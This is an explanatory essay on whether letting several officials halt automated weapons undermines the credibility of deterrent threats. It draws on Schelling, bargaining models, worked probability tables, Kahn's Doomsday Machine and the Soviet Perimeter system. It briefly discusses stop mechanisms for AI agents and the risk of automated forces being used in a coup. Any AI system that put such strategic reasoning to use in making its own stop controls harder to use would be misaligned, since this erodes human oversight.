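# Easy Stopping and the Credibility of Deterrent Threats by Automated Forces

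## Deterrence, halt authority and why they may conflict

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm that would outweigh the gains from it. States have mostly practised it with soldiers and crews who act on orders. Some states are now building automated forces, meaning weapons that, once activated, can select and carry out attacks without a further human order. Such a force needs rules about who may start it and who may stop it, and the rules for stopping it may affect how much an enemy fears it.

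Suppose a state announces that if its neighbour attacks, automated drones and missile batteries will strike the neighbour's ports and airfields. The state's own law lets any one of ten named officials, including ministers, senior officers and a judge, stop those weapons at any time. The neighbour's general staff reads both the announcement and the law. It might reasonably conclude that the retaliation will never arrive, since only one frightened official has to call it off. It might instead conclude that the state is careful, and that its weapons are unlikely to go off through a software fault or one general's bad judgement. Or it might conclude very little, because the law is poor evidence of whether a stop order would get through with the radio links down.

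### Threats, promises and the power to stop

A threat's credibility is the target's estimate of how likely the threat is to be carried out if the target defies it. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, says that a threat's effectiveness depends on how the adversary perceives it. A stop can therefore weaken the threat if the neighbour believes the ten officials would use it, even if they never would. It has no such effect if the neighbour has never heard of it.

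A threat also carries a promise, usually unspoken and usually called assurance, that the punishment will not come if the target complies. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, gives the example of a man with a gun who says "One more step and I shoot." The words deter only if the listener also believes that standing still will keep him alive. Schelling makes the same point about violence generally in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, where he says that violence can influence someone's choice while the person threatening it can still inflict or withhold it.

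Compellence is the use of a threat to make someone act, or stop acting, rather than to keep them from starting. The difference lies in who has to move first. A state that wants to deter lays its minefield and waits; a state that wants to compel has to start something painful and keep it up until the other side gives way. It follows, as Schelling observes, that a compellent action must be one its maker can stop or reverse when the enemy complies, since otherwise the enemy has no reason to comply. So a bombing campaign meant to force a withdrawal needs a working halt. The trouble with halts arises mainly in deterrence, where the punishment answers a single forbidden act and the attacker may hope that somebody will cancel it. (Once fighting has begun the two can run together, and the same drones may have to serve both purposes.)

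Launch authority is the power to order or activate an attack. Wellerstein (2020) reports that in practically every nuclear-armed state, the authority to order nuclear use appears to rest with a single head of state. Halt authority is the power to suspend, recall or end an attack that someone has ordered or that a sensor has triggered. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026), a framework for high-risk automated systems in general, gives reasons not to treat halt authority as simply the reverse of launch authority. Earlier approvals can remain valid while a later barrier blocks the action, and a veto works only on the path it governs. For example, an official who cuts the drones' satellite link cannot thereby stop a drone that received its orders before take-off. The framework also distinguishes the power to change the rules, including thresholds and the list of accepted identities. In the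 invented state, whoever maintains that list could reduce the ten halt holders to one overnight, so a neighbour that relied on the names in the statute could misjudge how many people can halt an attack.

The stop threshold is the number of holders who must agree before the force stops, which here is one. If the law had required six of the ten, a single nervous minister could not stop the force alone, but six people would have to reach each other in the first minutes of a war. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which concerns AI agents rather than weapons, notes this need for coordination wherever no party can secure a halt alone. It also says the system must authenticate every stop command, since one that obeys anyone who plausibly asks "can be commandeered as easily as halted". Without authentication, an enemy with a forged stop order could halt a deterrent force without persuading or frightening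 any official.

### When the halt comes

"Stopping the force" can mean several things, and an attacker has reason to care which.

A halt before release keeps the weapon from firing. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the US Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon engages a human target or otherwise uses lethal force. It argues that an operator with less time can end up approving attacks without judging them. The proposal would let operational commanders waive the rule and would exempt time-critical defensive systems. The exemption matters for weapons such as the Phalanx, a gun system on US Navy ships that Leys (2018) describes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*. Crews can set the Phalanx to engage incoming missiles automatically, because they could lose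 the ship while waiting for a sailor's approval.

Only some weapons can be recalled in flight. A bomber crew can turn around and a loitering drone can circle if its link holds, but nobody can call back a ballistic missile. Where recall is possible, the two sides can bargain in the minutes between launch and impact, and an attacker might count on doing so.

An order to end a campaign comes later still, after the attacker has suffered part of the retaliation. Leys imagines a case in which such an order cannot reach the weapons. The United States sends autonomous submersibles to sink any Chinese warship they meet in the South China Sea, and the two sides then destroy much of each other's satellite communications. Two weeks later the United Nations brokers a ceasefire. A submersible that has received no word of it sinks a Chinese cruiser, American officials admit that they cannot call the others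 off, and China leaves the talks. The scenario is fictional, but it uses systems that militaries have deployed or prototyped.

A halt before release weakens a threat more than a halt during a campaign. If the ten officials can act only before release, any one of them can spare the attacker the whole punishment, but if they can only end a campaign already under way, the attacker has to expect at least the opening blows.

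*The Law of Stop* describes proposals for another design, in which processors stop without an order unless someone periodically renews their authorisation. This is a cautious default in a civilian data centre, but in a retaliatory force it would let an enemy stop the weapons by killing the people who renew the authorisation. The enemy would then have another reason to attempt decapitation, an attack aimed at a state's leaders before they can order retaliation.

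### Why let few people start a force and many stop it

The simplest reason to give ten people the switch despite these drawbacks is that a mistaken attack is hard to undo. It kills people and may start a war, whereas a mistaken halt leaves the weapons in place and can usually be lifted, provided that the force survives the delay. Leys recalls the friendly-fire incidents of the Patriot air-defence system in the Iraq War, where the military had trained operators to trust the software in situations too fast for human reactions. Accepting a machine's output without checking it enough is known as automation bias. Leys also worries that two opposing automated forces could set each other off, as in the stock-market "flash crashes" that critics have blamed on trading algorithms selling against one another faster than people could follow. If more people can halt such an exchange, the odds are better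 that one of them will notice in time. But ten officials watching the same faulty display are little better than one, so the extra people help only if they have different information or at least different habits of mind.

The other reason for a broad power to halt is to guard against misuse by a small group. A human army contains many people who can refuse an order, and even dictators depend on them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that sufficiently advanced automated forces could remove this dependence, so that a head of state or a few officers might seize power with weapons that obey only them. Forethought proposes distributing control by passing orders through several officials or requiring approval from several high-ranking ones, possibly with judicial vetoes. A broad power to halt partly restores the soldier's ability to refuse, because if one person starts the machines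 against parliament, another can stop them. The analysis assumes AI well beyond what existed in 2025, but the ten-official law makes sense as insurance against a much cruder version of the same plot.

Nuclear planners have faced a related tension for decades. As Avin and Amadae (2019) describe it in *Autonomy and Machine Learning as Risk Factors*, deterrence presumably requires a system that always lets authorised people detect a threat and launch a response, and never lets unauthorised people launch. Giving more people the authority to halt helps prevent unauthorised launches, but it may make authorised ones less reliable, because each additional person could block a response the state intended.

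### How likely retaliation has to be

In its simplest form, the calculation has three quantities. Let *G* be what the attacker expects to gain, *C* the cost that retaliation would impose on it, and *p* the chance, in the attacker's own estimate, that the retaliation happens. The threat deters when

*p* × *C* > *G*.

If an attacker would gain 10 from attacking and lose 100 from retaliation, a chance of retaliation above 10% is enough to deter it. At exactly 10% the attacker is indifferent, and below 10% it gains on average by attacking. Any unit works if it is the same for the gain and the loss. This calculation assumes that the attacker is risk-neutral, meaning it considers only the average outcome.

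Easy stopping may reduce credibility without making deterrence fail, though people often conflate the two. Suppose the ten-official law lowers the neighbour's estimate of the chance of retaliation from 90% to 40%. Credibility has dropped by more than half, but the neighbour still does not attack. A much smaller drop, from 15% to 8%, would lead it to attack.

The simple condition leaves out the promise. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, holds that the deterrent value of a threat is proportional to the probability of punishment after a provocation *minus* the probability of punishment without one. Call the latter *q*. An attacker who may suffer the punishment anyway loses less by provoking it, so the condition becomes

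(*p* − *q*) × *C* > *G*.

If the neighbour sees a 5% chance that the drones will strike it unprovoked, through error or ambition, retaliation now has to be more than 15% likely to deter the same attack.

A halt affects both probabilities, so its net effect is hard to predict. To take an invented example, suppose that without a halt the neighbour puts *p* at 15% and *q* at 8%. The 7-point gap is too small to deter it, and it attacks. Now add a halt that mostly catches errors, so that *p* falls to 13% and *q* to 1%. The gap widens to 12 points and the threat works. But if the same halt also tempts officials to call off real retaliation, and *p* falls to 9%, the gap is only 8 points and the neighbour still attacks. The dispute is therefore over which probability a halt lowers more. Lonergan sees the same tension in military AI generally, where autonomy may make threats more credible but may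 ruin reassurance if nobody can easily reverse what the machines have begun, or even if the adversary is unsure whether anybody can.

### Why retaliation is tempting to cancel

A state makes its threat so that it never has to carry it out. If the neighbour attacks anyway, deterrence has failed, and officials face a different question from the one they faced when they wrote the law. Striking the neighbour's ports will not undo the damage to their own, and it may bring a second, worse round of fighting. Judged only by its effect on the rest of this war, stopping the drones can look humane and prudent.

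Schelling concedes that reprisals cannot undo an attack, but they can still leave the attacker with a net loss and so make another attack less inviting. Myerson suggests that a reputation for keeping one's word may be the main thing that makes both threats and promises credible, because a state that fails to respond may suffer further attacks that it can no longer deter. A halt holder therefore has to compare the losses from further fighting with the value of the state's reputation. If those losses would be 30 and the reputation is worth 20, cancelling the strike is better by 10, and a neighbour able to work this out before attacking will expect the cancellation. If the reputation is worth 40, the strike goes ahead.

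An official is less tempted to cancel a counter-strike when the state will need a reputation for firmness in later crises. That need is considerable after a border raid, but after a full nuclear exchange there may be no next crisis, and the temptation to cancel is then strongest. The temptation also shrinks when the counter-strike does some military good. Drones that destroy the airfields from which the next wave would fly defend the state as well as punish its enemy, so an official has much less reason to call them back.

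### Four positions, and the evidence behind them

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, lists ways for a state to make its commitments credible: it can reduce its own freedom of action, alter its future payoffs or manipulate risk. The debate about halts uses the same ideas. Some hold that easy stopping weakens deterrence, because an attacker who expects somebody to cancel the retaliation has less to fear. Some would make retaliation impossible to call off. The Soviet Union came close to this with Perimeter, its semi-automatic system for ensuring a nuclear reply if the leadership was dead. Others reply that the mere risk of retaliation is enough to deter when the punishment is terrible. Still others think that a halt the adversary can see makes war less likely, because it makes accidents rarer and the promise of restraint easier to believe.

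Most of the evidence on these positions comes from survey experiments, wargames and Cold War history concerning nuclear forces. No study seems to have varied the number of people who can halt a force and measured how an adversary interpreted the change. Readers must judge how far findings about nuclear launch apply to drones and submersibles. One difference between the settings is legal. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to initiate a nuclear launch. Autonomous conventional systems are already in use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes wide deployment in Ukraine, including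 an Estonian ground vehicle that navigates on its own.

Halting an autonomous force also differs from halting a nuclear launch, which is close to a single decision with one moment at which a person can refuse. A commentary from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that it is a mistake to judge an autonomous system's actions one at a time on a battlefield where it strings together hundreds of small decisions a minute. Halting such a system interrupts a process that has already done some damage and may resume. The halt may also be easier politically. Leys remarks that destroyed machines leave no grieving families, so a government that has lost only drones faces less public demand to hit back, and its enemy may expect it not to retaliate.

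The effect of a halt also depends on the size of the punishment. A nuclear reply can do so much damage that even a small chance of it deters, while conventional retaliation usually does far less. If the attacker's gain stays at 10 but its loss from retaliation falls from 100 to 20, the chance of retaliation must exceed 50% to deter, instead of 10%. A halt that lowers the neighbour's estimate of that chance from 60% to 40% would therefore leave a nuclear threat of 100 still able to deter, but not a conventional threat of 20.

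## The case that easy stopping weakens a deterrent threat

Schelling (1960) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that having more options often leaves a negotiator worse off, because the other side can see those options and will wait for the negotiator to take the one that the other side likes best. In his words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." The case against easy stopping applies this idea to weapons, since a state that can call off its retaliation has kept an option that its enemy wants it to use.

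Schelling illustrates the idea with a house sale. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Saying that he will go no higher is unconvincing, because the seller knows he would rather pay $18,000 than lose the house. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet and believes it, she can take $16,000 or keep the house.

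A deterrent threat has the buyer's problem in a worse form, since carrying it out usually hurts the state that made it. The state gains from binding itself to retaliate before an attack, because it never has to carry out a threat that works. Once an attack comes, the threat has failed, and Schelling points out that both sides then have an interest in undoing the commitment, though they may be unable to, especially if the state has staked its reputation. Being able to halt the force makes it much easier to undo the commitment, because one official can do it with a switch.

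### The game of chicken, with passengers

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Say a driver who swerves alone loses 1 while the other gains 1, nobody gains or loses if both swerve, and each loses 10 in a crash. Each driver wants the other to believe he will not turn. Schelling's driver speeds up until he cannot stop. If the other driver realises this, he must choose between losing 1 and losing 10, so he swerves.

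Now suppose the fast driver has passengers, each with a lever that turns the car aside. If the second driver thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody will pull a lever, he still swerves, because he would lose 1.2 on average by driving on and only 0.2 by swerving. At 95% he drives on. The break-even point is 90%, so the fast driver's commitment can work even if the second driver thinks somebody will probably pull a lever. A milder crash would lower the break-even point, to two-thirds if each driver lost 3.

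In deterrence, unlike in the game of chicken, the attacker moves first, so a state has to arrange beforehand that an attack will set off a response. Schelling shows with a simple two-player game that committing to one fixed action would not help the state. It has to commit to strike if the enemy attacks and not otherwise. An automated force that fires when its sensors detect an attack is a physical version of this commitment, which is much of its appeal. The ten-official law adds the condition that none of the ten officials objects.

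Binding oneself is also dangerous. If both drivers speed up at the same moment, neither can prevent the crash.

### Which commitments a halt undoes

The oldest device is to burn one's bridges. An army with a bridge behind it can retreat, and an enemy that expects it to may keep coming. If the army burns the bridge, the enemy has to consider what cornered soldiers will do. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling describes how Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island close to the Communist-held mainland. Evacuating them under fire would have been extremely difficult, so an attacker had to expect them to fight. Being able to halt an automated force is equivalent to leaving the bridge standing, or to keeping a fleet of transports at the beach on Quemoy. It undoes this device completely if the enemy knows of it and it works in time.

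The ability to halt a strike also changes who has what lawyers call the "last clear chance" to prevent harm. When only one driver can still prevent a road accident, the law holds that driver responsible. Schelling observes that when both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the one who leaves the last clear chance to the other. Automatic retaliation leaves it to the attacker, who knows that nobody can stop the response once he fires. If ten officials can stop the drones, the last clear chance returns to them, along with the blame. An official who lets the strike go ahead has in some sense chosen the deaths it causes, and this gives him a reason to stop it.

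Schelling also uses an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A bomb-maker walks past the London police unharmed because he carries nitroglycerin and keeps one hand on a rubber ball that would set it off. He could always decline to squeeze, so his safety depends, as he says himself, on what the police believe about his character. In Schelling's earlier book, a man who visibly wears explosives deters an assault much better if he has given up all control over them. The ten officials are closer to Conrad's bomb-maker, because their threat depends on what the neighbour believes about the character of all ten. They do have one advantage over him, since the drones fly unless somebody acts, whereas he must act to set off his bomb. An official who is frozen, missing or undecided therefore doesn't weaken this threat, though he would have spoiled one that needed his order.

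Delegation is perhaps the device closest to automation. A principal who expects to give way can send a firmer agent, who may have instructions that nobody can change in time or his own reasons not to yield. A car insurer can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it has a reputation to keep for the next accident. In the early 1960s some people proposed giving American theatre commanders authority to use nuclear weapons, and others wanted to put such weapons at the disposal of German troops. Schelling thought part of the motive was to replace civilian hesitancy with military boldness, or at least to make the Soviet Union think so. Software that fires on a sensor reading is an extreme agent of this kind, since it has no career to protect and no fear of the next round of fighting.

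A broad power to halt automated forces gives the decision back to the hesitant civilians whom delegation was meant to bypass. The size of this effect depends on who holds the power. An attacker would expect ten artillery colonels to be less likely to use it than nine ministers and a judge.

Two small countries told their forces in advance to disregard orders to stop fighting. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise if the country came under armed attack, whether or not the government ordered it, and to treat any order to discontinue in the government's name as false. A Swiss order of April 1940, which every soldier received, declared that Switzerland would fight and that any indication to the contrary was enemy propaganda. Both rules removed the government's power to halt the fighting in the one situation where an invader might be dictating its orders. Schelling guesses that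 they were mainly for discipline and morale, though he thinks they could also have made resistance more credible. He adds that such techniques can be quite dangerous. Soldiers who treat every stop order as a forgery will also ignore a real ceasefire.

A state that can easily halt its forces can still make some commitments. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, lists four ways to make a costly threat plausible: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing irrational. An easy halt rules out irrevocable binding. It also makes it harder to keep appearing irrational, since ten officials are unlikely to all seem mad. The victim can still be left unsure what would be rational, and may become less sure, because outsiders cannot easily work out how ten people would weigh the matter.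 The state can also still put up a forfeit, since it can keep the power to stop and lose a great deal by using it.

The American garrison in West Berlin was a forfeit of this sort. Its 7,000 soldiers could not have held off the Soviet army, but, as Schelling bluntly writes, they could die, and their deaths would have made it almost impossible for Washington to back down. Even with a working stop button, a president would have had to explain to the country why he pressed it.

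Schelling also draws a lesson about loopholes from Berlin. The Western commitment to West Berlin was sharply defined, and the Soviets left it alone. The commitment to the city as a whole was vague, and the West interpreted it leniently when the Berlin Wall went up. Schelling suspects that the Soviets expected this. He argues that deterrence usually fails because someone thought he saw an option that the threatening government had neglected to close. A statute naming ten people who can stop the retaliation would create such an option and make it unusually visible.

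These cases illustrate the argument but don't test it. The Soviet Union may have had several reasons for leaving West Berlin alone, and no one can know whether it would have done the same if the garrison had been weaker. Schelling admits that an observer can seldom tell whether a negotiator has limited his own options deliberately, by instinct or by accident.

### What it costs to back down

Few real commitments are absolute, so economists have built models in which a party can revoke a commitment at a cost. *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) considers two players dividing a cake of size one. Both announce at the same time the share they want, and each can later revoke this partial commitment at a cost. The payoffs come partly from the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division that maximizes the product of the two players' gains over having no deal.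 The commitments change which pairs of gains are possible. Under certain assumptions about the costs of revoking, the game has a single equilibrium, a pair of claims from which neither player would gain by departing alone. A player's equilibrium share always rises with her marginal cost of revoking, which is the extra cost of giving up a little more.

Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, has a simpler version that makes the mechanism easier to see. Two sides each demand a share. If the demands add up to more than the whole, each side chooses whether to stick to its demand or accept what the other's demand leaves. If both stick, neither gets anything. In the linear case, a side that accepts less than it demanded incurs a penalty of *k* times the amount it gives up.

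Suppose side A has *k* = 4 and side B has *k* = 1. A demands 0.7 and B demands 0.5, which together exceed the amount available by 0.2. If A gives way, it gets 0.5 but loses 0.8 for backing down, which is worse than getting nothing, so it holds firm. If B gives way, it gets 0.3 and loses 0.2, which leaves it with 0.1, so it does. B would have done better to demand 0.3 at the start. If A's *k* had also been 1, A would have kept 0.3 by giving way, and B could reasonably have held out for that.

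Dutta's game does not have a single equilibrium, as Muthoo's does, but a range of them. In each one the demands add up to exactly one, and A's share lies between

*k*<sub>A</sub> / (1 + *k*<sub>A</sub> + *k*<sub>B</sub>) and (1 + *k*<sub>A</sub>) / (1 + *k*<sub>A</sub> + *k*<sub>B</sub>).

If both sides have a *k* of 1, A gets between 33% and 67% of the cake. If A's *k* rises to 4, A gets between 67% and 83%. If it falls to 0.1, so that A can back down with almost no penalty, A gets between 5% and 52%.

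In these terms an easy halt is a low *k*. This separates the switch from the consequences of using it. With the same hardware, an official who stops a real retaliation might face an inquiry and lose office, or he might press a button in private and never have to account for it. An attacker should fear the first arrangement more. A legislature that wanted both a halt and a credible threat could therefore make every stop public and damaging to the person who ordered it. But the same penalty would apply to an official who thinks the drones are responding to a faulty sensor, and it might scare him out of using the switch when he should.

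A high penalty for backing down does not guarantee success either. Dutta notes that a larger demand strengthens the other side's commitment by making it harder to concede. If A had demanded 0.9 in the example, B would have gained 0.1 by giving way but lost 0.4 for backing down. B would therefore have stuck to its demand as well, and both would have ended with nothing. A threat attached to an outrageous demand can fail in the same way, however firmly the side making it is committed.

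The models carry over to deterrence only loosely. They concern the division of a prize, whereas a deterrent threat protects something one side already has. They also assume that each side knows the other's cost of backing down, which a foreign general staff would have to guess. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, as Dutta describes it, the parties make their demands before they know their own costs of revoking them, and commitment tactics can then waste part of the prize. Dutta (2024), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, lets the bargaining continue indefinitely and finds two kinds of outcome. The sides either agree at once, or make incompatible demands and hold out until one makes a costly concession. Between armed states, holding out could mean weeks of fighting.

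### When any one of many people can stop it

The bet on the house has a weak point. The seller can go to the third person and offer him a small sum to release the buyer. Schelling's remedy is to bet with many people, because rounding them all up would cost too much. Every one of them has to agree to the release, so each additional person makes the commitment tighter. Under the ten-official law a single person is enough to stop the drones, and each additional person makes the commitment looser. (A stop threshold higher than one would fall between these two cases.)

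A small calculation, with invented figures, shows how fast the commitment loosens. Let each of *n* holders stop a real retaliation with probability *s*, independently of the others. If any one of them can stop it, the retaliation goes ahead only when all of them leave it alone, which has the probability

*p* = (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose *s* is 0.1, so that each holder alone is 90% reliable. Suppose also that the attacker loses 100 if retaliation comes, and ignore the chance of unprovoked retaliation. An attacker who would gain 10 is then deterred if *p* is above 10%, and one who would gain 50 if *p* is above 50%.

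| Halt holders | Chance that retaliation goes ahead | Deters an attacker who gains 10? | Deters an attacker who gains 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | yes | yes |
| 3 | 73% | yes | yes |
| 6 | 53% | yes | yes |
| 7 | 48% | yes | no |
| 10 | 35% | yes | no |
| 20 | 12% | yes | no |
| 21 | 10.9% | yes | no |
| 22 | 9.8% | no | no |

Deterrence works with up to 21 holders against the smaller gain but fails with 7 against the larger one, even though each holder is as reliable as before. The last column also applies to the earlier conventional case, where the gain is 10 and the loss is 20, so a state that relies on drones can add far fewer halt holders than a nuclear power can before deterrence fails. An ally with a veto over the strike would count as one more holder.

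The result is very sensitive to *s*. If each holder would stop a real retaliation only 1% of the time, the threat would still deter with up to 229 holders against the smaller gain and up to 68 against the larger. If each would stop it 30% of the time, those limits would fall to 6 and 1. Nobody has measured *s* for ministers and judges in a war.

Independence is a strong assumption, because it means the neighbour could learn nothing from one official's decision about what the others will do. Real officials watch the same news, sit in the same meetings and belong to the same few parties. If they all thought exactly alike, ten of them would be no more likely to stop the strike than one, and *p* would stay at 90% however many there were. Partial agreement is more plausible. Suppose half of all attacks are so flagrant that nobody would stop the retaliation, while in the murkier half each official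 independently stops it with probability 0.2. Each official still stops it 10% of the time on average, but with ten officials the retaliation goes ahead 55% of the time instead of 35%, and it never falls below 50% however many more the state appoints. An attacker who could choose the kind of attack would choose a murky one, and the ten officials would then let the retaliation through only 11% of the time.

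Giving more officials the power to stop the retaliation may also make each one less likely to use it. An official who holds the switch alone knows that the decision is his, but one of ten may leave it to somebody else to take the blame for stopping a war effort. If that lowered each official's chance of stopping the retaliation from 10% to 3%, it would go ahead 74% of the time with ten officials, about as often as with three at the original rate.

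Differences between officials weaken the threat. Suppose nine would each stop a real retaliation 1% of the time, and a tenth would stop it 90% of the time. The average is again almost exactly 10%, but the retaliation goes ahead only 9% of the time, because the nine steady officials cannot make up for the tenth. The attacker also has a strong reason to identify the tenth and bribe or threaten him. Schelling notes in a footnote that rotating watchmen, or assigning them in random pairs, limits bribery and protects them from threats. A state could rotate its halt holders for the same reason, but rotation would not help with an official who would stop the strike without being bribed or threatened.

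### If retaliation costs little

All these figures take the officials' willingness to stop as given. It depends heavily on what they would lose by letting the retaliation run, and automation may change that. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, argue that autonomous weapons cut the price of using force in lives, money and political trouble. They point out that the United States lost 10% of its aerial personnel in Vietnam but not one pilot in 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015. (People flew those drones remotely, so the figure shows what happens when the crew stays at home rather than what autonomy adds.)

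The argument starts from the standard condition that a state is willing to fight if its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of what is in dispute, exceeds its costs of war. An 80% chance of winning something worth 20 gives an expected gain of 16, so the state will fight if war costs 5 but not if it costs 30. Its opponent can make the same calculation. If the opponent is weak and the threat would cost little to carry out, the threat is therefore believable without the costly proofs of resolve that states have traditionally used, such as large mobilisations or soldiers placed in harm's way.

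If that is right, a state has less need to bind itself, because it will want to carry out its threat. In the earlier example, the official cancelled the strike because letting it run meant 30 in further losses to protect a reputation worth 20. If the further losses were only 5, he would be better off by 15 letting it run. If each of the ten officials reasons this way and would stop a real retaliation only 1% of the time, it goes ahead about 90% of the time, and the number of officials hardly matters. This is the best reply to the claim that easy stopping weakens deterrence, but it is an inference from Sterbenz and Trager's argument, because their subject is a state that uses threats to press a demand. They also reason from existing models of crisis bargaining and do not test them against actual crises.

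The reply also covers fewer cases than it might seem to. Sterbenz and Trager distinguish what a state loses by sending the weapons from what it loses in the war, which depends mostly on what the enemy does in return. Between states that can badly hurt each other, autonomous weapons reduce the losses from sending them but hardly change the losses from the war. An official who can send drones with almost no loss still has to fear the missiles that may come back, so he has as much reason as ever to halt the drones. A weak neighbour would probably have believed the threat anyway. So low losses from sending the weapons keep easy stopping from weakening a threat mainly where the threat was already more than credible enough.

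Even against a weak opponent, an official may balk at killing civilians or breaking the law, however little the strike would harm his own side. Sterbenz and Trager also expect states with these weapons to start disputes over smaller matters that were not worth a war before. When the stakes shrink along with the losses, an official has less reason to cancel a strike but also less reason to let it run. But they also expect strong states to rely more on their reputation for following through, since other ways of showing resolve will look too expensive or stop working. A state that has staked its reputation loses more by backing down, so its officials should be slower to use a halt. Sterbenz and Trager warn that the same concern for reputation makes wars more likely.

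Between equally strong states, automation may even remove a commitment that easy stopping leaves in place, which is the risk to soldiers' lives. If machines had garrisoned West Berlin, a Soviet advance would have destroyed equipment instead of killing soldiers, and a president could have stopped there with far less political damage. Sterbenz and Trager think that as machines take over the fighting, a willingness to risk human lives will become a stronger sign of resolve, and that states facing strong opponents will keep using soldiers as trip-wires. A state that replaces its border troops with drones and also gives ten people the power to stop them weakens its commitment in two ways. Keeping some soldiers alongside the drones would restore part of that commitment without removing anyone's power to stop the drones.

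## The case for retaliation that nobody can call off

If an attacker is bolder because somebody might stop the retaliation, one remedy is an irrevocable threat, which nobody can call off, not even its maker, once the enemy has done what it forbids. The character of the ten officials would then be irrelevant, because none of them could stop the retaliation. Strategists have more often rejected this idea than recommended it, but at least two governments have moved some way towards it.

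### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described the purest version in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. Air Force Magazine later reprinted part of the chapter as *Herman Kahn’s Doomsday Machine* (2014). Kahn imagined that for about $10 billion the United States could build a device able to destroy all human life. The builders would bury it deep underground and connect it to a computer and hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device. Coding errors aside, Kahn wrote, this would seem to be the "ideal" deterrent against a direct attack, since a Soviet premier who ordered one would kill himself and his whole population.

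According to the Hudson Institute, the think tank Kahn helped to found, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The machine he described does well on most of these. It is frightening because it would end human life, inexorable because an enemy could neither destroy the buried device nor talk anyone out of using it, and persuasive because the threat is easy to understand. Its assumed price was low compared with the American defence budgets of $100 billion a year that Kahn could imagine. Its safety from accidents is less clear, given his remark about coding errors, and it is not controllable at all.

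Kahn accepted that the machine maximised the chance of deterrence working, but he ruled it out because a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically." As an invented example, suppose that ordinary nuclear forces fail to deter once in a hundred years and that the resulting war kills 100 million people. Suppose the machine fails only once in a thousand years, but kills all of the roughly 3 billion people alive in 1960. Although the machine fails a tenth as often, it kills an average of 3 million people a year, compared with 1 million for the ordinary forces.

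Kahn was not satisfied even if humans controlled the trigger. He doubted that any Western government would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. He thought most leaders would rather accept near-surrender or a large risk of surprise attack. So he objected to both the scale of the killing and the lack of control, and only the second objection applies to drones that strike a neighbour's ports.

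Kahn also imagined a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine" for lesser provocations. The United States would write a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and a computer with full knowledge of world affairs would blow up the world at the first violation. He expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine and publish their own code, and he thought the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side's machine. Two states can therefore make irrevocable threats with incompatible demands.

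The hurried machine exaggerated a real difficulty. Kahn (1960), in *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, distinguished deterring a direct attack on the United States from deterring very provocative acts elsewhere. In an extract published in Air Force Magazine, Kahn argued that a threat of mutual homicide is not credible against anything short of a direct attack, even if the government means it, and particularly if the challenge is ambiguous. With an automatic trigger, it no longer matters whether the government has the will to act, but somebody still has to define the provocation in terms that a sensor can recognise. A computer can count five nuclear explosions, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether gradual pressure on Berlin, or a few unmarked soldiers crossing a border, was provocative enough to trigger retaliation. Irrevocable threats therefore suit sharply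 defined acts, and an enemy can still do a good deal without committing one.

### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a system with Perimeter, nicknamed the Dead Hand. It went on combat duty in 1985, according to a West Hawaii Today article (2012) about Colonel Valery Yarynich, the officer assigned to make it work.

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) explain that Soviet leaders would activate Perimeter only if they feared losing the ability to command their nuclear forces. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* describes how the system, once on, checked seismic, light and air-pressure readings for signs of a nuclear attack.

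If the readings suggested that a nuclear weapon had exploded, the system checked for a working link to the war room of the General Staff. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, if the link worked and between 15 minutes and an hour passed with no further signs of attack, the system shut down, on the assumption that living officials could order any counterattack themselves. If the link was dead, authority to launch passed at once to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the usual chain of command. That person might be a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer.

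The people in the bunker, three officers according to Field (2019) in *Strangelove redux*, then had to decide whether to launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch codes to the surviving missiles. Perimeter was not fully irrevocable, because leaders could leave it off, the General Staff could take over while it could still communicate, and the officers could refuse to launch.

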